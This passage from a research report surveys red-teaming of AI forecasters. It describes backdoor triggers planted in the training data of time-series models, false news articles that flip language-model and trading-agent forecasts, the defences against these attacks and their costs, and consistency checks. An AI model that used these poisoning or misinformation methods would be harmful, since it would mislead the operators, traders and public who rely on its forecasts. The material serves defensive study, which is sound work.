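The experiments tested much shorter delays. The target pattern took up seven of the forecast's 12 steps, so it could start at most five steps late. That is 25 minutes on the California data, which has a reading every five minutes. Within this range the attack worked without any knowledge of the victim's model. On the California data, one version brought forecasts to an average distance of 17.2 from the target pattern, compared with 22.0 for BackTime. On weather data, the distances were 3.7 and 23.2. A much simpler method copies its trigger from real readings that came before something similar to the target pattern. It did nearly as well on the California data, with a distance of 18.6.

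### Why a back-test misses a backdoor

Real past data rarely contain the trigger, so a standard back-test measures accuracy on clean inputs, and these attacks are designed to preserve that accuracy. BackTime reduced accuracy on the California data by too little to raise suspicion, and on three of the five data sets the poisoned models were more accurate than the clean ones.

If the test data come from the poisoned archive, the backdoor can even improve the model's back-test score. In the ten-hour example, the model forecasts 90, 85 and 90 after the wobble, and the archive contains the same values, so the forecast is scored as accurate.

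### Tracing the data

A red team can start by listing every source in the archive, who can write to it, and whether an untouched copy exists elsewhere. If the company that reads the meters still has its own record of 99 for hour 7, comparing it with the archive's 90 exposes the false drop. The team has to repeat this check whenever the model learns from new data. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, 2025) identifies continual retraining as a security threat to satellite forecasting models.

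When there is no second copy, the team can use the attackers' methods to decide where to look. BackTime poisons the moments that a clean model forecasts worst, so the team can inspect those first, although many will be real surprises such as storms. Nguyen and colleagues prove, for a simplified forecaster, that a backdoor works better the more alike the poisoned stretches are, so the team can also look for groups of near-identical stretches followed by near-identical changes.

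### Searching the model for a trigger

If a contractor trained the model and the data are not available, the red team can search the model itself for a trigger. The European Space Agency held a public competition to develop methods for this. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, report that 217 teams took part. The teams received 45 poisoned models that forecast spacecraft telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends back about its condition. The organisers built these models for the competition, using a type of network that the agency may put into operation. The competition closely resembled an exercise an operator might run, but it did not test a system in use.

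The organisers had altered only a thirtieth of the original data to plant each trigger, and each model had learned to repeat its trigger in the forecast. If *X* is a clean input and *f* is the model's forecast, the true trigger *T* therefore roughly satisfies

T = f(X + T) − f(X)

The winner first tried 35 simple shapes, such as steps and waves, and kept the one that produced a strong response with a similar shape. After refining this guess with small changes and gradient descent, the winner put it into the right-hand side of the equation, used the result as the next guess, and repeated the process.

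The organisers scored each reconstruction by its average error as a share of the trigger's range. The winner scored 0.044, the organisers' own method 0.150, and a blank guess 0.173. Only half the teams beat the blank guess, many of them by reusing a solution that another participant had published.

A real search would be harder than the teams' search, because they had a clean model to compare with and knew both how long the trigger was and that the model would repeat it. The winner's equation would not find BackTime's trigger, because that trigger changes with the readings before it and the target pattern doesn't repeat it.

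### Retraining on part of the data

Another option is to train several models, each without one of the data sources, and compare their forecasts on the archive's own readings. In the ten-hour example, a model trained without the poisoned source would forecast about 100 after the wobble, while the full model would forecast 90. That difference exposes both the trigger and the poisoned source. The method fails if the attacker poisoned every source. Training on random subsets instead probably wouldn't help, because each would contain some of the poison. A red team can test the method by planting a trigger in a copy of the archive and asking colleagues who don't know where it is to find it.

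Further training on trustworthy data can also weaken a backdoor. With 5% of the training data, Xiang and colleagues removed between 18% and 52% of BadTime's effect, depending on the data set. With half of the data, they removed between about 86% and 95%, but a victim who uses that much has redone much of the training. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed about the same whether or not the backdoor was gone, so the victim can't use it to decide when to stop.

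TimeGuard is a defence for victims who don't know which data to trust. Nguyen and colleagues first adapted 13 defences from other fields, but most gave little protection. Some discard suspicious windows but judge all the variables together, so the clean variables hide the few poisoned ones. Others look for windows on which the model's training error behaves unusually, but in forecasting the error on poisoned windows soon looks like the error on clean ones.

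TimeGuard judges each variable separately and begins training only on windows that pass two tests:

- A model that runs backwards can reconstruct the past from the future. The attacker planted a link from the wobble to the drop, which need not work in reverse.
- The window does not closely resemble many others, as copies of a planted pattern would.

It then gradually admits more windows, up to half of the data. The results against BackTime are below. A greater distance from the target pattern is better for the defender, and PDB is the best of the earlier defences.

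| Data | Distance, no defence | Distance, PDB | Distance, TimeGuard | Change in clean error with TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California traffic | 14.2 | 22.4 | 39.3 | +2.5% |
| Weather | 15.9 | 56.4 | 66.5 | −0.5% |
| Electricity transformers | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.44 | +14% |

On the transformer data, which are the closest to what a utility uses, TimeGuard barely beat PDB and made everyday forecasts noticeably worse. However, unlike PDB, TimeGuard doesn't need any data that the victim already knows to be clean. Training with TimeGuard took 1.58 times as long as usual. When Nguyen and colleagues redesigned BackTime to evade both tests, the distance on the California data was 30.6, so the defence still worked but less well.

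Distance from the target pattern is also an incomplete measure of safety, because a forecast can miss the attacker's target and still be badly wrong. Against a fixed random trigger on the California data, TimeGuard raised the distance to 104.7, about three times the 35.6 that Lin and colleagues measured for clean models without a trigger. The two studies used partly different models, but the gap suggests that the trigger still disturbed the forecast, moving it somewhere the attacker had not chosen. A red team should therefore also measure how far the trigger moves the defended model's forecast.

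## Planting false news for language-model forecasters

An attacker needs access to a utility's archive to poison it, but anyone can publish an article that a language-model forecaster might find when it searches the news. Two studies from the autumn of 2026, both run on private copies, measured how far false articles can shift such a forecaster's predictions.

### From article to probability

Lu and Zhang tested a common five-step design. One of their questions was whether Tether, a company that issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, would become insolvent in 2025.

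1. Search: the model writes five short queries. A search program compares them, and the question itself, with the articles collected in the previous 60 days and returns the 20 closest in meaning.
2. Relevance rating: the model rates each article from 1 to 6 and keeps up to ten that score at least 4.
3. Summary: the model reduces each remaining article to a few bullet points.
4. Forecasts: the model reads the bullet points, lists reasons for and against, and gives a probability. It does this five times.
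5. Aggregation: the system reports the median of the five probabilities.

Without interference, the forecaster gave a 0.15 probability that Tether would become insolvent. When the archive included five invented articles about missing reserves and regulators' findings, it gave 0.95. A prediction market had put the probability at 0.09, and Tether did not become insolvent.

None of the five steps checks whether a reported event took place. The relevance rating even helps the attacker, because an article written to influence one question is very relevant to it. Invented articles scored 5.8 on average and genuine ones 3.4.

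The attacker in both studies can only publish articles. The articles read like ordinary news and contain no instructions to the model, so a filter that looks for malicious instructions would not flag them.

### Small models and a large archive

Lu and Zhang tested forecasters on 500 questions with known outcomes, using their archive of 17.4 million articles. The forecasters ran on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. A single false article flipped 56% of the forecasts that had opposed the attacker. Three articles flipped 70%, and ten flipped 89%.

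The placebo of five balanced articles shows how much of the effect comes from the false content. Lu and Zhang ran it on a standard forecaster and on a stricter one, which kept no more than five articles and only those rated 5 or 6:

| Forecaster | Direction of attack | Five false articles | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 74% | 30% | 44 points |
| Standard | No | 62% | 17% | 45 points |
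| Stricter | Yes | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Stricter | No | 65% | 24% | 41 points |

The well-known 56% figure for one article has no placebo correction, because every placebo run used five articles. The figure is well above the 12% noise floor, but the net effect of one article must be smaller than 56%.

The stricter forecaster was more accurate on clean data but easier to push towards "yes". Lu and Zhang attribute this vulnerability to its filter, which removes a larger share of genuine articles than of false ones. Under attack, 3.7 of the 5 articles it kept were false, compared with 4.1 of 10 for the standard forecaster. This explanation is plausible, but the stricter forecaster was also told to give more weight to how rarely such events happen, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. For attacks towards "no", the stricter forecaster was not clearly more vulnerable.

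Five articles moved the average forecast by almost the same amount whether their label named a major news agency (0.215) or an obscure site (0.212). Lu and Zhang conclude that the model ignores where news comes from. But the publisher's name may never have reached the forecasting step, because the summary step is meant to extract only points that help with the forecast and can easily drop the name. A developer could test this by keeping the name through to the last step.

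A larger doubt is that the forecasters did poorly even without an attack. With access to news, the three had Brier scores between 0.184 and 0.250, where lower is better. Only 15% of the events in the questions happened, so always answering 0.15 would score 0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15², or about 0.13. Market prices scored 0.074.

Reading the news made the small models less accurate. The standard forecaster scored 0.159 without articles and 0.250 with them, because of the bias towards "yes" that the placebo revealed. Lu and Zhang were attacking forecasters that already overreacted to genuine news, and a better forecaster might have been less easily swayed by false news.

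### Stronger models believe it too

Zhang and Stadie tested this with five much more capable models, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic figures. In one example, a system forecast that Disney's shares would rise 1.4% over five days. After its search returned an invented report of a $2.5 billion fine, it forecast a 2.4% fall.

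Zhang and Stadie placed a false article at the top of the five passages that each model received. The article flipped 82% of the opposing forecasts about shares and 74% of those on prediction-market questions. When they reran the share questions without an attack, 17% flipped. The flip rate under attack was highest for political forecasts, at 88%, and lowest for sports forecasts, at 51%.

A genuine article in the same position changed only 22% of decisions about shares, compared with 64% for the false article, and 17% of decisions on the prediction-market questions, compared with 52%. The possible decisions were up, down or too small a move to act on for shares, and yes or no for the other questions. This shows that the models do not simply follow whatever they read first, but not that they find false news more convincing than true news, because the attacker's article reported something dramatic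 about the exact question and the genuine one usually did not.

The models could not reliably tell the difference either. When Zhang and Stadie asked them to judge one passage at a time, they flagged 98% of the false articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine passages. A model cannot check an event that happened after its training, so surprising true news looks much like an invention. When told that exactly one of five passages was false, the models picked it out 94% of the time, but a forecaster in normal use gets no such hint. In their explanations of attacked forecasts, the models relied on the invented event 95% of the time and questioned it only 6% of the time.

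### Does the forecaster find the article?

Zhang and Stadie then left each system to find the article in the archive. They compared a system that searches once with rebuilt versions of two deployed systems, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok-based forecaster. In the table, exposure is the share of runs in which the system found the article, and the flip rate covers all runs, whether or not the system found it.

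| Questions | Single search: exposure, flip rate | AIA copy: exposure, flip rate | Grok copy: exposure, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 17%, 33% | 88%, 33% | 90%, 41% |
| Politics | 33%, 31% | 98%, 63% | 97%, 74% |
| Economic figures | 28%, 30% | 89%, 46% | 83%, 57% |
| Sports | 23%, 16% | 88%, 22% | 85%, 26% |

On share questions, the single search and the AIA copy have the same flip rate for different reasons. Across the full set of share questions, 76% of opposing forecasts flipped when the single search found the article, and 20% flipped when it did not. The single search found the article in 17% of runs, so its overall flip rate was 0.17 × 76% + 0.83 × 20%, or about 30%. More than half of these flips came from runs in which the model never saw the article. In the AIA copy, nearly every run found the article, so the attack caused most of the flips.

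Once the AIA copy had read the false article, it resisted somewhat better than single searches did. When placed in the search results, the article flipped 54% of the AIA copy's opposing forecasts about shares, compared with 80% for single searches using the same models. Most of this protection came from reading more passages, since the false article was one of about 22 instead of one of five. Averaging ten agents added little because most of them had read the same story. The protection also depended on the model, and the flip rate rose to 96% when Zhang and Stadie ran the AIA copy with Grok 4.20.

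In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA copy's supervising model flagged that the event came from a single report or was missing from other coverage. But in Zhang and Stadie's version, the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only when the supervisor is highly confident, and doubt about a source rarely produces high confidence. When the system searched for itself, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast in the direction the false article suggested.

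These exposure figures probably reflect the design of the systems more than how they would behave on the live web. Each archive held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages. Ten agents that each make up to six searches and read five passages per search can read 300 passages, as much as a tenth of the smallest archive, although many will be repeats. They would probably rarely miss an article on the exact subject of the question. The real web is much larger, and commercial search engines rank sites in their own ways.

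However, a larger archive does not necessarily protect a forecaster. If Lu and Zhang's articles were spread evenly over time, each search covered roughly two million of them, and the forecaster still found 84% of the false articles. The rate was high partly because their systems read the top 20 results instead of the top five. Neither study tested whether a real news service would pick up a new article from an unknown site in time.

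Another limitation is that Zhang and Stadie had to choose some of the rebuilt systems' settings themselves. Stadie co-wrote the technical report on the AIA Forecaster with Alur and colleagues, so a basic misunderstanding of that design is less likely. Still, only the companies can say how often their own systems would find such an article.

Without publishing anything false, an operator could estimate how often a forecasting system's searches would return a planted article. The operator could pick recent genuine articles from minor outlets, each closely related to a question the system is working on, and count how often its searches return them. That rate would be a rough upper limit for a planted article from an unknown publisher.

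### Two false stories that disagree

An attacker might want to make a forecast useless rather than push it in a particular direction. Zhang and Stadie tried this by giving models two false articles that implied opposite movements in the same share price. A careful analyst who read both would probably become less certain.

Adding two conflicting false articles made the models' forecasts more confident. The share of forecasts too close to zero to act on fell from 68% to 31%, and the typical forecast almost doubled in size. In one example, a model was given false reports that Texas Instruments had won an $18.5 billion contract and that the US government was suing it. The model forecast a rise of 4.0% when the contract was listed first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit was. In most other cases the order mattered less, and the content of the articles determined which one the model followed.

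The models' written explanations mentioned the conflict 83% of the time, but none of the 614 explanations hedged about the direction. Someone who saw only the numerical forecast would not know that the evidence was contradictory. The AIA copy did slightly better because agents that chose opposite sides partly cancelled each other out, but it too was more likely to give a firm forecast than when it had read no false news.

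### Harm that average accuracy hides

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. An attacker also has a view on each question and is right on 60, independently of the forecaster. The attacker then plants articles that make the forecaster adopt the attacker's view every time.

| | Right where the attacker is right (60 questions) | Right where the attacker is wrong (40 questions) | Total right |
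|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster alone | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Forecaster under attack | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The forecaster has changed 48 of its answers, and its accuracy is the same. But the attacker now decides every answer and knows them all in advance. A trader could use that to buy before the forecaster's clients do. The forecasts are also no longer independent, so clients who combine them with other forecasts gain less than the accuracy suggests.

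Zhang and Stadie found a similar pattern on their share questions. The false article happened to point to the correct answer on 96 questions and to the wrong one on 87. The forecasters' accuracy rose from 46% to 86% on the first group and fell from 50% to 15% on the second. Overall, accuracy rose from 48% to 52%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

In this test, though, the forecasters had little accuracy to lose. They predicted the direction of share prices correctly 48% of the time, no better than chance. An attack is hard to detect from average accuracy only if the attacker is about as accurate as the forecaster, which is likely for share prices over a few days but not for easier questions. When Lu and Zhang pushed every forecast towards "yes", the standard forecaster's Brier score worsened from 0.250 to 0.451, which any operator would notice. Pushing every forecast towards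 "no" improved the score to 0.217, because most of the events did not happen.

A red team knows which way it pushed each forecast, so it can expose this kind of harm by reporting accuracy separately for questions where it pushed toward the actual outcome and questions where it pushed away from it. An operator under a real attack doesn't know which way the attacker is pushing, so monitoring accuracy may not reveal the attack. Checking which articles each forecast relied on is more promising.

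The effect is also weaker for longer-term forecasts. On a separate set of share questions, the false article flipped 72% of forecasts for the next seven days and 54% of those for the next 30. People also act fastest on short-term forecasts, which leaves the least time to discover that a story is false.

### False news and trading agents

False reports moved markets before language models read the news. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 index of US shares lost about $136 billion within three minutes. In 2021, a false press release about a partnership with Walmart raised the price of Litecoin, a digital currency, by about 30% before Walmart denied it. A trading agent, a language model that decides when to buy and sell, replaces a person who might have checked the report first.

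*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) is the largest test of such agents so far, covering about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. False news changed 62% of the agent's decisions, while text that told the agent to ignore its instructions changed only 14%. A model that resists malicious instructions can therefore still be easy to mislead with false facts. None of 150 decisions changed when repeated without an attack, so random variation does not explain the result. But the study had no placebo, so some of the effect may come from adding any text at all.

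Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. On a few of the strongest attacks, GPT-4o changed 44% of its decisions and GPT-5 changed 45%, so a newer model with more reasoning did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed immune when the false items were labeled as adversarial, but it changed its decision 46% of the time when Wang and Saxena presented the same items as ordinary headlines. A red team that labels its false articles may therefore conclude that a vulnerable system is safe.

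Wang and Saxena also found that sources matter. Removing the source from a false report of a chief executive's arrest cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. This seems to contradict Lu and Zhang, but they changed the name of the outlet that published the story, whereas Wang and Saxena removed a source mentioned within it, such as federal investigators. A model could easily be influenced by one and not the other. The evidence from the arrest story is also limited, since it comes from one stock and five runs per wording.

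Profit is an even less reliable sign of an attack than forecast accuracy, because a trade the attacker causes can still make money if the stock's price moves the right way. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading in six stocks, starting with $10,000 each time. Repeated false good news left the agent with $1,309 more on average than it would have had without an attack, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Repeated false bad news left it with $309 less.

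Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, saw the same thing in an agent that traded Bitcoin over 60 days in 2023. The agent earned 23.5% without an attack and 22.3% under their own attack, which changed its decision on 16 of the 60 days. False news from an older method raised the return to 52.7%, which an operator who watched only the returns might have mistaken for good performance.

False articles made up 69% of what the Bitcoin agent retrieved but changed only 27% of its decisions. When the agent was given a summary of recent price movements, the number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11. This is a sensible safeguard, but a difference of five days is too small to show that it works. The attacker in this study was also much stronger than someone who can only publish articles, because the method altered the agent's instructions and learned from its past decisions.

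A brief attack can be costly too. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines on a single day of a 14-month simulation, in ways that human readers would not see. This reduced annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points. The average loss was 3.67 points, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). The system still made money, so Rizvani and colleagues think its owners would probably not notice the loss.

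Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, replayed one month of trading in about 100 large US stocks. An agent free to choose its own tools earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% when false stories were added, so it did worse with the false stories than with no news. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps earned 5.8% with false news, and its portfolio's value fluctuated less. Yan and colleagues warn that this steadiness is misleading, because the false stories still influenced the agent's decisions and it only spread its money more widely. The exact returns mean little because the test covered one month and left out trading costs.

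### What the defences stop and what they cost

The simplest defence is a list of approved publishers. Lu and Zhang allowed only the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their archive. This removed false articles from unknown sites with almost no change in accuracy. The defence depends on how well the system can verify who published an article, and they recommend signed news feeds or verified web domains. The list also excludes small outlets that may be the first to report a local event, and an average over 500 questions might not show the resulting loss of accuracy.

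Passage filtering uses a model to judge each retrieved passage and removes those it classifies as fabricated. In Zhang and Stadie's test, it removed 99.7% of the false articles, but models also misclassify much genuine news, so it removed 34% of genuine passages and 47% of fresh genuine articles too. The loss of fresh articles is the most worrying, because fresh news is the main reason to give a forecaster a search tool.

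Partitioned retrieval divides the archive into separate parts. Zhang and Stadie used eight parts, made one forecast from each and reported the median. If seven forecasts are 0.15 and the eighth, based on a part containing a false article, is 0.95, the median is 0.15, whereas the average is 0.25. The method protects the forecast as long as most parts are free of false articles.

The table shows how well each defence worked against the attack it suits best, and what it did when there was no attack. The first row comes from Lu and Zhang's small models and the others from Zhang and Stadie's share questions, so the table does not rank the defences.

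| Defence | Flip rate without and with the defence | Cost when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher list | 74%, 14% | Almost no change in Brier score |
| Passage filtering | 74%, 23% | 27% of decisions change; 34% of genuine passages lost |
| Partitioned retrieval | 82%, 14% | 21% of decisions change |
| Filtering and partitioning together | 33%, 11% | 29% of decisions change; 39% of genuine passages lost; 48 model calls per forecast |

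Even without a defence, rerunning the system changed 18% of decisions for the single search used to test filtering and 9% for the group of eight forecasts used to test partitioning. The combined defence changed 29% of decisions, so it is responsible for roughly 20 of those percentage points. The changed decisions were not measurably less accurate, but more of them were decisions not to act. The share of forecasts too small to use rose from 62% to 76%. This might be expensive for a trading firm but acceptable to a government office that wants a second opinion.

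Partitioning can even improve a weak forecaster. Lu and Zhang's similar method, which makes a separate forecast from each article, improved the standard forecaster's clean Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. It prevented their small models from becoming overconfident, as they had when reading many articles together.

Attackers can defeat each of these defences. In Lu and Zhang's test, a modified attack raised the flip rate back to 77% despite the publisher list. Zhang and Stadie found a kind of false article that flipped 32% of forecasts with or without the filter, and a set of four articles that raised the flip rate under partitioning to 38%. The combined defence withstood four articles, but sixteen raised the flip rate to 18%. That met their preset standard for defeat, although the test had only 42 questions and 9% of forecasts flip without any attack.

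Partitioning also requires control of the archive, so a system that searches the open web cannot use it in this form. The AIA and Grok designs, which found the false article most often, both search the web, so they can use only one of the defences that Zhang and Stadie tested, the filter.

Changing how a system combines opinions may protect it better. Wang and Saxena compared a single trading agent with teams of several models on eight stocks. When three analysts debated and a trader read the whole debate, false news changed 74% of decisions, about the same as for the single agent. When the analysts instead reported to another model that weighed their views and passed a summary to the trader, false news changed only 9%. This intermediate model always influenced the result, whereas the AIA supervisor does so only when it is highly confident. Without an attack, this second team chose to trade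 only one of the eight stocks, which is too few to show whether it would also have ignored a true report of an arrest.

Zhang and Stadie suggest a similar change, in which the supervisor would give less weight to an event reported by only one source. This would require no extra model calls, since the supervisor already notes such doubts. Nobody has tested it, and it would slow the forecaster's response to genuine exclusives, which also start with one source. The supervisor would need to count independent reports rather than articles, because several articles can repeat the same false claim.

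When software acts on its own forecasts, the operator can also limit the damage by capping how much money the software can move based on one unconfirmed report. Wang and Saxena recommend this but did not test it. The cap works even if the model treats a false story as true. Its main cost is the part of the profit the operator gives up on a true story until a second source confirms it.

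## Contradictory answers and rare conditions

A red team can find weaknesses in a forecasting system without planting or altering anything. It can ask a language-model forecaster several related questions and check whether the answers contradict each other, or test a numerical forecaster under conditions more extreme than any in its training data.

### Betting against a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.60 to an event and 0.55 to its opposite. If it traded at those prices, an opponent could sell it two contracts, one that pays a dollar if the event happens and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The opponent would take in $1.15 and pay out $1 either way, gaining $0.15. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the opponent would buy both contracts instead.

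The same argument applies to "A and B", which cannot be more likely than A alone. If the forecaster gives 0.40 to A and 0.50 to "A and B", the opponent buys the contract on A for $0.40 and sells the contract on "A and B" for $0.50. Whenever the contract on "A and B" pays out, the contract on A does too, so the opponent gains at least $0.10.

For conditional questions, the probability of "A and B" must equal the probability of A times the probability of B if A happens. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.50 to A, 0.60 to "B if A" and 0.40 to "A and B". The first two multiply to only 0.30, so the opponent can profit from three trades, one of them in a "B if A" contract that refunds its price if A does not happen.

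| Trade | Price | A and B happen | A without B | No A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell "A and B" | +0.40 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy "B if A" | −0.60 | +1.00 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Buy 0.6 of a contract on A | −0.30 | +0.60 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Gain after all trades | | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that probabilities are consistent with one another exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

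The bets are mainly a way to measure contradictions, since few forecasters trade on every answer they give. But contradictions can do harm even if nobody bets on them. Two departments might ask the same question in different words and prepare for different futures, or someone who wants a particular answer might reword the question until they get it. The test also doesn't require known outcomes, so a red team can run it today on questions about 2035. Using unresolved questions avoids most of the date leakage that spoils back-tests.

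### The first tests

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put 380 forecasting questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, in 1,220 variants. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted a score above 0.2 as a strong violation:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
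| Quantities such as the 100-metre world record move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explained few of these failures. When the testers asked exactly the same question four times, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as when they reworded it.

Researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong inconsistencies between its answers to opposite questions fell to 2.9%, but those between its answers to reworded versions of the same question rose to 17.3%. A red team should therefore keep some checks secret from the developers, who might otherwise fix only the contradictions they know about.

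*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into an automatic test with ten checks. The original questions came from prediction markets and news articles, and GPT-4o wrote logically related ones. Another model call rejected sets whose logic did not hold. Each forecaster then answered every question without seeing its other answers.

An answer set failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. The same gap counts as more serious when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, often failed. In each cell below, the first figure is for market questions and the second for news questions. The correlation is positive if less consistent forecasters also had worse Brier scores.

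| Check | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Rewording | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| "A and B" | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| "B if A" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

Consistency on conditional questions was the best guide to accuracy, while the check on opposites was useless for predicting accuracy on news questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested a limited selection of forecasters, and that consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because better models tend to do better at both.

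### Models of 2026

Newer models do much better on simple checks. In *Latent Coherence* (2026), Potash gave seven models short sets of records and asked questions that depended on a hidden cause. For example, a claim comes from a news source that may be careful or careless:

- The model gives a 0.7 chance that the source is careful.
- It gives the claim a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless.
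- The overall chance should therefore be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the model answers 0.65 when asked directly, it contradicts itself.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own calculations by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had larger average gaps, equivalent to roughly 6 and 9 points for a probability near 0.5. All seven models passed simple checks in almost every case. Longer reasoning did not make the answers more consistent.

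A forecaster that has to search for its own evidence can be much less consistent. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with a news search on questions from ForecastBench. The probabilities it gave to an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the average squared error was 0.047, equivalent to every pair missing by about 22 percentage points. This may be partly because GPT-5.1 is an older model, but the searches may also matter. Potash's models saw the same records for every related question, whereas a search about an event can return different articles from a search about its opposite. A red team could test this by giving the forecaster the same articles for both questions and checking whether the error shrinks.

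The way someone asks for a forecast also affects the answer. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for the probability that a share's next-day return would fall in various ranges. They measured inconsistency by the profit an opponent could guarantee per dollar staked, which ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

They then varied the questions they asked GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about all 14 ranges at once almost eliminated the contradictions, but questions that linked two shares or several days produced more. Adding irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," also produced more, and the worst of these remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. A red team that only asks isolated questions without irrelevant remarks may therefore miss contradictions that ordinary users would run into.

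Searching for severe failures, rather than testing at random, can also help. Fluri and colleagues tested a chess program on pairs of positions that differed only by rotating or mirroring the board, which should not change the evaluation. A search that favoured positions with large discrepancies found up to nine times as many severe failures as random testing. A red team could similarly start from a question that produced a small contradiction and vary its dates, thresholds and wording to look for a larger one.

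Forecasts can be implausible together without breaking any rule of probability. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an agent that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. Together, these forecasts imply that if Russia did invade another European country, Austria would very likely be among the targets. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems, finds that leading agents rarely fail simple logical checks, so it has a model look for implausible combinations like this one and revise the forecasts.

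### Consistent and wrong

More consistent AI forecasters tend to be more accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91 across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, and 0.85 across FutureSearch's nine agents. But a huge difference in consistency can come with a small difference in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar's least consistent model allowed about a hundred times as much guaranteed profit as the most consistent one, while all the models' Brier scores lay between 0.197 and 0.216. FutureSearch's measure of consistency also depends on how far its reviewing model moved the forecasts. If that reviewer is a good forecaster, the measure partly shows how close each agent came to a good forecast, not only how consistent it was.

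A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. One that always answers 0.5 passes seven of the ten consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues used, including those on opposites, rewording and "A and B". It fails the conditional checks because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5, and these checks were among those that tracked accuracy best. But an inaccurate forecaster can also pass all ten. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

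Planted news could also produce answers that are consistent but wrong. If a forecaster finds the same false report however the question is worded, it might give 0.95 to a company's insolvency and 0.05 to its survival. A contradiction would appear only if some searches missed the report, so passing these checks is not evidence that the news is genuine.

Making a forecaster consistent does not always make it more accurate. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest correction sets both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was right and the correction makes it too high.

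Paleka and colleagues tried similar automatic corrections and found no reliable gain in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues did better by training a small model to revise the forecaster's answers after reading its reasoning on all the related questions. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.8% for the smallest mathematical correction. Averaging ten forecasts of the same question improved it by 6.6%, so some of the benefit may come from forecasting more than once. A contradiction means that at least one answer is wrong, and a red team can best find out which by reading the forecaster's written reasoning.

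### Storms missing from the training data

Numerical forecasters answer a fixed question, so the red team varies the conditions instead of the question. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI weather model trained only on weaker storms can forecast a very strong one. A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

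The researchers trained five versions of FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. The first used all the data. The second left out every moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Cyclones are rated from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger ones have lower pressure at the centre, so this removed roughly the storms of Category 3 and above. The third version, a control, left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. The fourth left out strong storms only in the North Atlantic, and the fifth only in the western Pacific. The researchers trained each version five times and tested the resulting 25 models on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

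The models trained on strong storms forecast the test storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The models trained without strong storms rarely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals, whereas pressures in Category 5 storms fall below 970. If a forecast started after a storm had become very strong, these models predicted that it would weaken. The control version did about as well as the version trained on all the data, so having less training data does not explain the failure.

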